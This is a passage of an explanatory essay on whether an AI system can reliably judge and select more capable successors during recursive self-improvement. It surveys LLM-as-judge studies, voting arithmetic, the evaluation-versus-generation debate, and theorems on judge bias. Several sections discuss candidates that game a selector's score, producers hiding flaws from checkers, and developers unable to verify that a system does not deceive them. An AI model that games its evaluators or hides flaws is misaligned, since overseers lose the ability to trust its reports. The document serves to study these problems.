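# Whether an AI System's Own Judgment Can Recognize Successors Better Than Itself

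## What it means to recognize a better successor

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and if this step repeats, there is no obvious limit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as feedback through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing hardware, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for making the next. The argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

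Good's argument addresses designing successors but not choosing them. A system that proposes changes to itself will presumably propose many that are useless or harmful, so something has to accept or reject each one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reduces this process to a proposer, which generates modified versions of the system, and a selector, which must decide in finite time whether to adopt each one. Working systems have roughly this structure. Examples in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches an archive of modified agent programs, and Self-Harness, which edits the software around a model and uses regression tests (checks that old abilities still work) to choose among the edits.

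The selector can stall progress by rejecting real improvements, or it can accept a version that is no better. The damage from a wrong acceptance can spread, because the accepted version writes the next round of proposals and may also judge them. Unlimited improvement therefore requires a selector that still works when the candidates (the proposed successors) are more capable than whoever or whatever assesses them. The report calls this difference in ability the capability lead. It also follows *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) in distinguishing a verifier, which is a procedure whose acceptance guarantees the property in question, from a judge, which is a person or model that rates work by its own assessment without guaranteeing that the property holds.

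*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that, in the fully general case, no computable selector that always reaches a decision can both avoid every false improvement and catch every available one. The proof relies on candidates whose behaviour depends on the selector's own decision about them, and engineers do not usually build successors this way. If the designer limits the evaluation and the number of proposals, a selector can meet both guarantees by checking everything. However, those guarantees cover only improvements in the bounded score, and the theorem does not address the practical question of whether a higher score means a better system.

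### Checking, comparing and ranking

Recognizing good work can mean three things. A judge can check whether one answer meets a standard, such as whether a proof is valid or a program sorts every list correctly. It can decide which of two answers is better, which it can do correctly without knowing whether either is good. It can also decide which of two systems is better overall, based on many answers from each. Choosing a successor nearly always means comparing two systems, the current version and the candidate.

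*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic judges that were better at scoring single answers were not always better at ranking systems. The study tested 48 judges. Forty were large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) under various prompts, and eight were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. This means that the judge and the voters agreed on the order of roughly 91 or 92 out of every 100 pairs of systems. Several small reward models came close.

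A test on single answers measures how many errors a judge makes, but a ranking of systems also depends on which systems those errors favour. Errors that affect every system about equally don't change the ranking. A much smaller number of errors can change it if they all favour one system.

### External ground truth and open-ended tasks

In some fields, nobody has to rely on the judge because there is external ground truth, a result that does not depend on the judge's opinion. The rules of chess determine which of two programs won a match. Code passes or fails each test in a set. A proof checker, a program that goes through a formal proof line by line, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. An engineer can time two matrix multiplication routines to find out which is faster.

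Anyone can read these results without understanding why the winner is better, just as a beginner can read the score of a match between two grandmasters. External ground truth is therefore attractive for self-improvement, because in principle it stays available however far a successor surpasses its predecessor.

However, only the proof checker in these examples is strictly a verifier, since code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Each result also settles only a narrow question. A chess match shows who wins under a particular time limit, and a proof checker can't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

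Chen and colleagues rank such signals in a hierarchy, with formal verifiers at the top, followed by tests and other results of running code, then learned judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. In a survey of 1,250 papers, they find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. They present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, which seems right. The pattern also has an obvious confounder, since any improvement is easiest to demonstrate in fields with good checks.

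A task is open-ended when there is no agreed procedure for deciding which of two answers is better. Chen and colleagues mention creative writing, dialogue and research taste as examples. Many tasks are only partly open-ended. A laboratory can run a proposed experiment and measure the result, but people may disagree for years about whether the experiment was worth the money.

Researchers use human votes on Chatbot Arena as a reference because the votes do not depend on the opinion of the model that later judges the same two answers. But voters are also making judgments, so a model that disagrees with them may have worse judgment, better judgment, or different tastes, and researchers cannot tell which from the votes alone.

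### A judge who is right 55% of the time

Suppose that system A is better than system B, and that a judge compares their answers to 1,000 questions. On each question the judge prefers A's answer with probability 0.55, which is barely better than a coin flip. Its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one question doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

Over 1,000 questions, A should get about 550 votes. The standard deviation of that count, the typical size of its random variation, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 15.7 votes. A would lose its majority only if its count fell to 500 or lower, more than three standard deviations below the expected count. A, the better system, therefore wins a majority with a probability of about 99.9%. With only 100 questions, that probability would be about 82%.

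Now suppose the judge prefers A's answer with probability 0.45. The arithmetic is the same with the two systems exchanged, so the majority favours the worse system with a probability of about 99.9%. Asking more questions makes this wrong result more likely. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general version for juries in 1785. As the number of independent voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and 0 if each is right less than half the time.

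The two judges' accuracy differs by ten percentage points, which is too little to notice from a handful of verdicts. Telling them apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 270 questions for which the better answer is already known. Such questions are easy to find in chess or arithmetic. They are much harder to find when the task is open-ended or the candidates are too capable for anyone available to check, which is when people most want to use a judge.

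The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the judge's margin over chance, so a judge who is right 51% of the time needs about 24,000 comparisons to match the 99.9% that the 55% judge reaches with 1,000. A judge whose accuracy falls towards one half as the capability lead grows therefore needs many more comparisons. Below one half, it does harm by choosing the worse candidate more often than not. A chain of successors requires more comparisons still, because every decision in it has to be right. Twenty decisions in a row are all right 98% of the time if each is right with probability 0.999, but only about 2% of the time if each is right with probability 0.82.

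### Noise and systematic error

The 55% judge's errors are noise, falling on both sides and mostly canceling out. Systematic errors go in the same direction across many judgments, so averaging more judgments doesn't remove them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that asking more questions reduces the sampling noise in a judge's scores but not the uncertainty about the judge's quality. If the scores have only two levels, such as right and wrong, and the judge does better than chance with the same error rates for every candidate, its scores recover the true ranking given enough data, even when nobody knows the error rates. With three or more levels, this is no longer guaranteed, and in some cases even unlimited data from such a judge cannot determine the order.

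An inaccurate judge can rank two systems correctly if its error rates are the same for both, while a more accurate judge can rank them wrongly if its error rates differ. Suppose system A answers 70% of questions correctly and system B 60%. One judge passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever system wrote them. It therefore passes 54% of A's answers and 52% of B's. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, but with 5,000 answers from each system the judge still ranks A first about 98% of the time. A second judge makes no mistakes on A's answers and passes all of B's right ones, but it also passes half of B's wrong answers because it favours B's style. It passes 70% of A's answers and 80% of B's, so on any large sample it ranks B first, even though it judges about 90% of answers correctly, compared with 60% for the first judge.

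So a weak judge may be good enough to select successors, and a fairly accurate one may mislead. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Five language models re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, and all five had low agreement with individual votes. Yet two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of 23 clear-cut pairs of systems from 25 verdicts a pair. The votes themselves needed samples of 50 or more on eight of those pairs. GPT-6 Luna, also inexpensive, failed to reproduce the voters' preference on 16 of the 23 at any sample size up to 100. Because 100 is a low limit, Luna's margin on some of the 16 may be tiny rather than reversed. The reference is also popular taste. Haiku agreed with the voters more closely than two larger models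 from its own developer did, but Han and Kim note that this does not make its verdicts more correct.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because it averages out only the errors that vary from judge to judge. Averaging out the errors that vary from question to question requires more questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with a standard formula. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompt styles each. Its ρ was 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would carry less information than five independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge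 did better than the whole panel. Repeating the question to one judge adds even less than adding judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from the same small model had correlations of 0.94 or more, so ten votes would carry barely more information than one.

Accurate models can still share errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies, each right on 91–93% of the items in one benchmark, and found an error correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was still far more accurate than that of the ten-judge panel, so accurate judges remain preferable. But agreement among three such models on a candidate is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

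In self-improvement, the most worrying systematic error is one that the judge and candidate share, since they may be versions of the same model. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a related bias in web search, where language-model judges significantly favoured search systems that used language models to rank results. They also describe a case from earlier work in which an entry built to suit a publicly known automatic judge ranked 5th under that judge but 28th under human assessment. Selection can produce the same effect unintentionally, because a process that generates many candidates and keeps the highest scorer will tend to favour those that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

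### Three views

On one view, good work is easier to recognize than to produce, so a judge can pick out candidates more capable than itself. A rival view holds that a judge cannot recognize ability greater than its own, and that once a candidate is far enough ahead, the judge's verdicts become random or favor work like its own. Others think that outcomes reveal the better candidate, as when a match shows spectators which player is stronger even though they could not have followed that player's reasoning.

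The disagreement is about a few questions, most of them measurable. Do models judge better than they produce, and on which tasks? As the candidates' capability lead over the judge grows, does the judge's accuracy level off above one half, fall to one half or fall below it? How many of its errors does a judge share with the candidates, and can debate or some other aid correct them? The last question is whether AI research yields enough outcomes, soon enough and at an acceptable cost, since outcomes cannot replace judgment otherwise.

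## The view that good work is easier to recognize than to produce

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave this view its usual wording in AI research, "evaluation is easier than generation". Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this "a very general property that holds across many domains". He was defending a plan in which AI systems would do most alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) and people would focus on evaluating it. The plan would save little effort if evaluating a result took as much effort as producing it.

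Most of Leike's examples are familiar. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match and which players are good, although hardly any of them could play at that level. Shoppers compare smartphones they could not build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be essentially random if such brief assessment didn't work.

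He also lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the ingredients without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood that market. It is easier to write your own signature than to decide whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

As evidence from academic research, Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike considers this rate incredibly high, but if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them. The actual committees were therefore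 only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong.

Another problem with using these figures to support self-improvement is that reviewers are mostly researchers of about the same ability as those they review. The figures show that reviewing takes fewer hours than writing, but a self-improving system needs judges that can assess work they could not have produced in any number of hours.

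Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said in an online discussion in 2022 that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every area of research and development. He thinks a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science, the field he knows best, can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also thinks software is easier to verify than to write if the evaluator can use it, get clear explanations and ask for good tests, and that a quantum computer is much easier to check than to build if the person checking can run experiments on it. Judging a machine-learning result, he says, usually takes more data than the paper contains, such as an independent replication.

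Several of these conditions bring in external ground truth. Replications and tests on a quantum computer are measurements, and the scoreboard provides football spectators with much the same kind of information. These examples therefore support the idea that people recognize good work by its outcomes at least as well as they support confidence in judgment. Leike calls it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than production when there is no feedback from the real world. If a reviewer fears that a program contains hidden malicious code, running it to check isn't safe. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

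### Sudoku, factoring and P versus NP

In computer science, the claim has an exact form. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, states the open question of whether a problem that can be verified in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no for many problems, but nobody has proved it.

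Sudoku solutions are generally easier to check than to find. To check a completed grid, a program confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. To fill in the grid, it may have to try many combinations and backtrack. On larger versions of the puzzle, the time needed to check a solution grows slowly, while every known general method of solving can take exponentially longer.

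Factoring is another example. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in any practical amount of time. Anyone who receives the two primes can confirm the answer by multiplying them. (Factoring might still turn out to be easy, even if P and NP differ.)

The view is strongest for problems like sudoku, where it makes no difference how much more capable the solver is than the checker. A short program can check the solutions of a system vastly more capable than any person. But the program needs a rule that defines what counts as a solution, and the solver must supply evidence short enough to check.

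### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a developer who can check answers automatically can let a model attempt a task many times and reward the good attempts, which trains the model with many informative corrections.

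Wei names five properties that make a task suitable. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, one of his examples, has all five. Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on this problem by generating and testing many candidate solutions. But the task of choosing a better general-purpose AI system has these properties only in part.

| Property | Packing hexagons | Choosing a successor |
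|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | The smaller outer hexagon wins | Agreement on some abilities, such as arithmetic, but not on research taste |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes for short questions, no for projects that last weeks |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, if enough computing power is available |
| Low noise: the check follows quality closely | Yes | Varies with the test |
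| Continuous reward: solutions have a ranking, not just pass or fail | Yes, by size | Yes for test scores, which may leave out what matters |

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of those proposed so far. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei points out, hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

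He does not claim that checking is always easier. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but testing its effects on health would take years. Some tasks become easier to check after preparation. With an answer key, anyone can mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading every line of a solution. But somebody has to write the key or the tests, and the judge may be unable to do so for candidates well beyond its own level.

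### How the view would keep self-improvement going

Suppose a system of ability *c* can reliably rank candidates only up to ability *c* + *d*. It accepts a candidate near the top of that range. The new version then judges candidates up to its own *d* above itself and accepts a better one in turn. No judge ever has to assess a system far beyond itself, so a modest lead at each step would be enough for unlimited progress.

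How far the chain can go depends on how *d* changes from round to round. Suppose *d* starts at 100 points on an arbitrary scale, so the starting system can judge candidates up to 100 points above itself. If every successor can also judge 100 points ahead, every ten rounds add 1,000 points. If *d* halves each round, the gains are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on (100 divided by the number of the round), the total has no upper limit, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 1,000 points. If *d* reaches zero at some level of ability, progress by judgment alone ends there.

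The argument also assumes that judging ability rises along with producing ability. Selecting the candidate that writes the best code does not necessarily produce a better judge of code. The argument also requires someone or something to propose improvements small enough for the current judge to assess.

Leike (2023) describes a chain of this kind in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, although he wants it for supervising AI systems. At the lowest level, people evaluate an AI system's work unaided. At the next, they evaluate harder work with help from an assistant that has learned only tasks from the level below, such as a model that points out possible bugs. The people and the assistant together then supervise an assistant for the following level. Leike warns that people quickly reach tasks where they can't tell when to trust the assistant, and he expects evaluation to get worse at higher levels.

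For Leike, such a method therefore only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, and he doesn't claim that it will scale indefinitely. It could eventually stall without undermining his optimism, though a stall would rule out unlimited self-improvement.

Even a positive *d* may be too small to be useful. In *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog*, the AI safety researcher Aaron Scher objects that evaluating automated research may be a little easier than producing it, but not by enough to matter. He doubts that it will be enough to tell bad work from anything better. Choosing among successors requires finer distinctions, because after the obviously broken candidates are gone, the selector still has to tell a slightly better system from a slightly worse one.

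### Problems selected because they are easy to check

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the P versus NP intuition comes from a biased sample. Computer scientists put a problem in NP because its solutions are easy to check. It isn't surprising that checking is easier than solving within that class, and we can't infer from this that the same is true of problems outside it.

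He offered a counterexample from the theory of computation. A program halts if it eventually stops running. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that people who delegate work don't need a general method. Suppose a customer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. That program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. The customer can't tell whether they are, but can reject the program and ask for another. Christiano compared this with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that measuring it would take special equipment, the customer can ask for a taller one.

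Other commenters objected to the comparison with NP. In complexity theory, the checker receives a proof along with the answer, whereas Wentworth's checker gets only a program. If the program's author also had to supply a short proof that it halts, checking would be easy. One commenter offered a better example than Wentworth's: multiplying two large primes is easy, but deciding whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it. Even there, the producer could make checking easy by disclosing the two primes as a proof.

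Wentworth answered that the problem arises when the producer has a reason to hide something. An adversary can search for bad work that looks easy to check and passes the check, so the customer never realizes it should have been rejected. He also thought that everyday experience is misleading in the same way as NP, because people tend to outsource tasks whose results they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

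Christiano accepted that finding a flaw may be very hard when an attacker can hide it anywhere, but argued that confirming a flaw someone else has found is usually easy, and that AI systems could do the finding. He cited a contest for programs that conceal malicious behaviour, and thought laypeople could quickly understand the winning entries once somebody explained the trick. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples to this claim. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour to recognize, then ten, then a hundred, and using fields where a demonstrated attack settles the argument. Another commenter added that confirming reported flaws never establishes that none remain.

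Christiano has the stronger argument about halting. An engineer almost never needs to judge every possible program, and refusing to accept incomprehensible work is a sensible policy. But the policy could stall self-improvement. If systems increasingly work in ways their predecessors can't check as they get better, a selector that rejects everything it can't check will reject the improvements too.

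Asking again also doesn't help with candidates that the judge wrongly believes it has checked. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements and the judge accepts 9 of them, but also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, or about 10 candidates. Because real improvements are so rare, even this small error rate makes slightly more than half of its acceptances mistakes. Requesting another 1,000 proposals leaves that proportion unchanged. Reducing the rate of wrong acceptances to 0.1% would lower it to about one in ten.

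### Candidates that depend on the selector

*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a precise version of Wentworth's adversary. The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The current system scores 0. The proposed successor runs the selector on its own code, then outputs 0 if the selector would accept it and 1 if the selector would reject it. Either decision is therefore wrong, because the selector accepts a candidate that is no better than the current system or rejects a real improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way.

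The result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. The paper extends it to a selector that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Letting the selector use randomness doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate. Keeping the selector's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but one still exists.

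No selector can meet both guarantees, but one that rejects every candidate avoids all false improvements, and one that accepts every candidate misses no real ones. A more useful selector would require a formal proof that each candidate is better, much as Christiano's customer asks for something checkable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after finding such a proof. For the score used in the theorem, any selector that requires a proof never accepts a false improvement but misses infinitely many real ones.

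Limits on running time and on the number of proposals restore both guarantees, and under these limits the self-referring candidate no longer works. It would have to run the whole selector inside itself, and the selector takes longer than the time limit it imposes on each candidate.

The paper also shows how far a better score within the time limit can diverge from real improvement. In an example with ten tasks, the starting program solves all ten but takes slightly longer than the limit on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and fail another completely. After five updates, its score has risen in every round and reached 5, but it now solves five tasks instead of ten.

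The second result, the decline from ten tasks to five, is more worrying in practice because it needs no adversary and no self-reference, whereas the impossibility theorem requires a candidate that responds to the selector's own decision. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the decline, but the designer must already suspect that the usual limit is too short to show it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a selector that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always finishes with an answer. But a person might not choose any better.

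### Refrigerators, contractors and ciphers

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) claims that if he researched almost any object in his home in depth, he would find defects that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. He didn't know to look for these defects when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem.

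A single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano had argued about earlier, illustrates the mechanism. The machine blows cold air into the room and hot air out through the hose. Warm outdoor air leaks in to replace the air that leaves, which undoes some of the cooling. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the machine feels only the cold air. Someone who knows about the leak can compare two designs in a minute, or measure the temperature across the room. A buyer who has never thought of the leak won't take that measurement, even though the result would be easy to read.

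Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim, because checking can be difficult and still be easier than producing. He argued that undetected flaws in a refrigerator would count against the principle only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center denied that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy. Christiano did not take part in the discussion.

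Shah is right about the comparison, but a self-improving system needs a judge that ranks candidates above its own level correctly more often than not, which neither version quite describes. The judge can do this even if the work is hard, and the greater difficulty of building the candidate doesn't help it. A shopper who can't build refrigerators may be able to rank them this well, or may reliably prefer the one with the brighter display.

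Wentworth also explained why P and NP are little help in choosing a refrigerator. To treat the choice as an NP problem, he would need to write down a test that a refrigerator passes exactly when it is the best one for him, judged by his long-term values. He has no idea how to write that test, and a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because neither what he says nor what he buys fully reflects those values. One commenter responded that the choice isn't yet a computational problem, so it can't be one that falls outside NP. If somebody could write a quick program that gave each refrigerator a correct score, choosing the best one would be easy.

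The phrase "hard to verify" can refer to two different difficulties. One is computing the answer. Factoring is hard even though everyone knows what a right answer is, and faster hardware or a cleverer algorithm helps. The other is knowing what to look for. Choosing a refrigerator might take only trivial computation, but a buyer who can't specify what "better" means needs to know which questions to ask, and more computing power doesn't help with that. Sometimes the judge also lacks information. Wentworth gives the example of a biology paper whose result a reader can't confirm from the paper alone, however much computing power or good sense the reader has.

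A contractor's code can be hard to check for all of these reasons. The customer wants it to do what they need and to have no security holes. In principle, the customer could write a formal specification and have a program prove that the code satisfies it. Wentworth argues that writing the specification is often as much work as writing the code, even when the customer understands the requirements well enough to write one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write software, finds that verifying code has become harder than writing it. Any test that developers can build only approximates what people want, and training a model to pass the test widens the gap. Even so, customers accept useful software every day. They try it, report what annoys them and get a corrected version, which often works well when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

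A customer can tell much less by looking at a security design, because a cipher with a fatal weakness scrambles messages as convincingly as a good one. In another exchange, Christiano said there was basically no question that recognizing good ciphers is easier than inventing them. His opponent answered with AES, which protects much of the world's data even though nobody can yet prove it secure. Designing AES may have taken only about a tenth of the effort cryptographers had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, including discovering the attacks it would have to withstand.

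Whether good work is easier to recognize than to produce can depend on what the judge knows. A cryptographer who knows the attacks can assess a new design in less time than it took to invent, while a buyer who has never heard of them can't assess it at all. A cryptographer judging a more capable candidate's design may be in the buyer's position, since the candidate may know attacks that no person has discovered. If the candidate or a rival demonstrates such an attack, the judge can see that it works and that the design is weak. Failed attacks, however many, would not prove that the design is strong.

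Wentworth's fallback position is that one such property can be enough to block delegation. If a system must not deceive its developers, and they can't verify that it doesn't, checking its other properties won't make it safe to use. Xu answered that developers can detect some forms of deception, which gives them evidence about the rest and a reason to change how they train the system. Wentworth's argument is stronger for safety than for capability. A successor with an unnoticed weakness may still be better overall, so a judge that overlooks some properties can rank two systems by capability correctly, as long as what it overlooks doesn't consistently favour the worse one.

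## The view that a judge cannot see past its own level

Sceptics argue that when two candidates are both above a judge's own level, the judge's errors consistently favour the worse one. Without an answer key, a judge can only grade by what it believes. Where a better candidate is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the candidate's answer as a mistake. Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring candidates therefore keeps those that agree most with the judge, including where it is wrong, and pulls candidates towards the judge's level instead of past it.

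*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a university researcher's blog post, compares a judge that cannot see past its own level to a fifth-grader grading their own paper. Nobody notices the failure, because a grader with the same blind spots as the author gives the work high, confident marks.

If the argument holds, the judge does worse than a coin flip when it evaluates candidates above its level.

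### Ten yes/no questions

Suppose a judge answers ten yes/no questions and gets seven right. Candidate A gets the same seven right plus one more, and candidate B gets the same seven plus two more. There is no answer key, so the judge marks both candidates against its own answers.

| | Questions 1–7 | Question 8 | Question 9 | Question 10 | True score | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
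| Judge | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 | 10 |
| A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 8 | 9 |
| B | right | right | right | wrong | 9 | 8 |

A loses a mark on question 8 because it is right and the judge is wrong. A and the judge both get questions 9 and 10 wrong, and because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, A gets credit for matching the judge. B answers question 9 correctly and loses that credit. A perfect candidate would score 7, lower than either A or B.

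The same judge ranks candidates worse than itself well. A candidate that misses one of the judge's seven right answers and adds none scores 9, and one that misses two scores 8. But the first candidate, with six right answers, gets the same score as A, which has eight. The score measures how far a candidate is from the judge, whether it is better or worse.

If the current system is also the judge, it gives itself 10 out of 10, so it would never accept a successor that had to score higher than it did.

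### Judge bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the argument an exact form. Every answer has a true score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a second score from the judge. The judge bias for a candidate is its average score from the judge minus its average true score. Let *b* be the candidate's true average, *p* the share of its right answers that the judge passes, and *q* the share of its wrong answers that the judge fails. Then

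judge bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are right but fail. In the example, the bias is +0.3 for the judge's own answers, +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. It falls by 0.2 each time the true score rises by 0.1, which reverses the ranking. A constant bias would leave the ranking unchanged.

Their Proposition 1 covers any number of yes/no questions. If every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, the more accurate of two candidates always scores lower against the judge's answers. A candidate with accuracy *b* matches the judge where both are right, which is the judge's accuracy *x*, and where both are wrong, which is 1 − *b*. Its score is therefore *x* + 1 − *b*, which falls by one point for each point of accuracy the candidate gains.

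A second result drops the assumption about which questions the candidates get right. Let *r* be the agreement rate, the share of a candidate's answers that the judge scores correctly. The bias can then be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. If *r* is 90%, the judge could give 70% to a candidate whose true score is 80%, and 75% to one whose true score is 65%. The judge is therefore only guaranteed to rank two candidates correctly if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), here 20 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing the order at a two-point difference would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

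This is a worst-case bound, and judges with much lower agreement can rank well, as the 55% judge did earlier.

Dorner and colleagues ran two experiments in 2024 using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the first, they used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were right, to grade GPT-4 itself, Claude Sonnet, a perfect answer sheet and two invented models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. This reversed the true ranking, but the experiment was partly artificial because the invented models fixed some of Claude's mistakes and made no new ones. In the second, Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, graded ten leading models of the day, and the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

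In the final version of the paper, Dorner and colleagues repeated both tests with a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its errors at random. This judge preserved both rankings almost perfectly.

### Judges with some true labels

A developer who knows the right answers to some of the questions can correct the judge's bias. The judge marks a large number of answers. On the smaller set of questions with known answers, the developer measures how far off the judge's marks are on average, then adjusts the overall score by that amount. With enough known answers, the corrected scores rank the candidates properly however biased the judge is.

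The main theorem limits how many labels the judge can save, based on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. With the judge, each label can replace at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score. Each label then replaces at most two, so a developer who would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited.

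If the candidate is also right on every yes/no question the judge gets right, a label is worth at most 1.125, so the developer still needs about 889 labels. In the ten-question example, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by less than 3%, because the developer can learn almost nothing from the judge's marks about which of A's or B's answers are right.

In practice, using a judge mostly saved fewer labels than the theorem allows. On MMLU, it cut the number of labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped, but the saving was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

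This is a much milder conclusion than the reversal. Halving the number of expert labels is useful, and the best combination of judge and labels never does worse than the labels alone. The theorem also assumes that the judge is no better at marking than the candidate is at answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. So the theorem can't settle whether good work is easier to recognize than to produce. It shows how little a judge can reduce the need for expert labels on tasks where recognizing good work is no easier.

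Later work has mostly refined the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with one that estimates the judge's error rates directly, and derives conditions under which this method gives more precise scores. Developers can also show the judge the known answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggle on questions they could not answer themselves, but that a small model with good human-written reference answers agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones.

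Self-improvement is difficult on open-ended tasks because the labels come from people, who may be no better at judging the candidate than the model is.

### Candidates that lose some of what the judge knows

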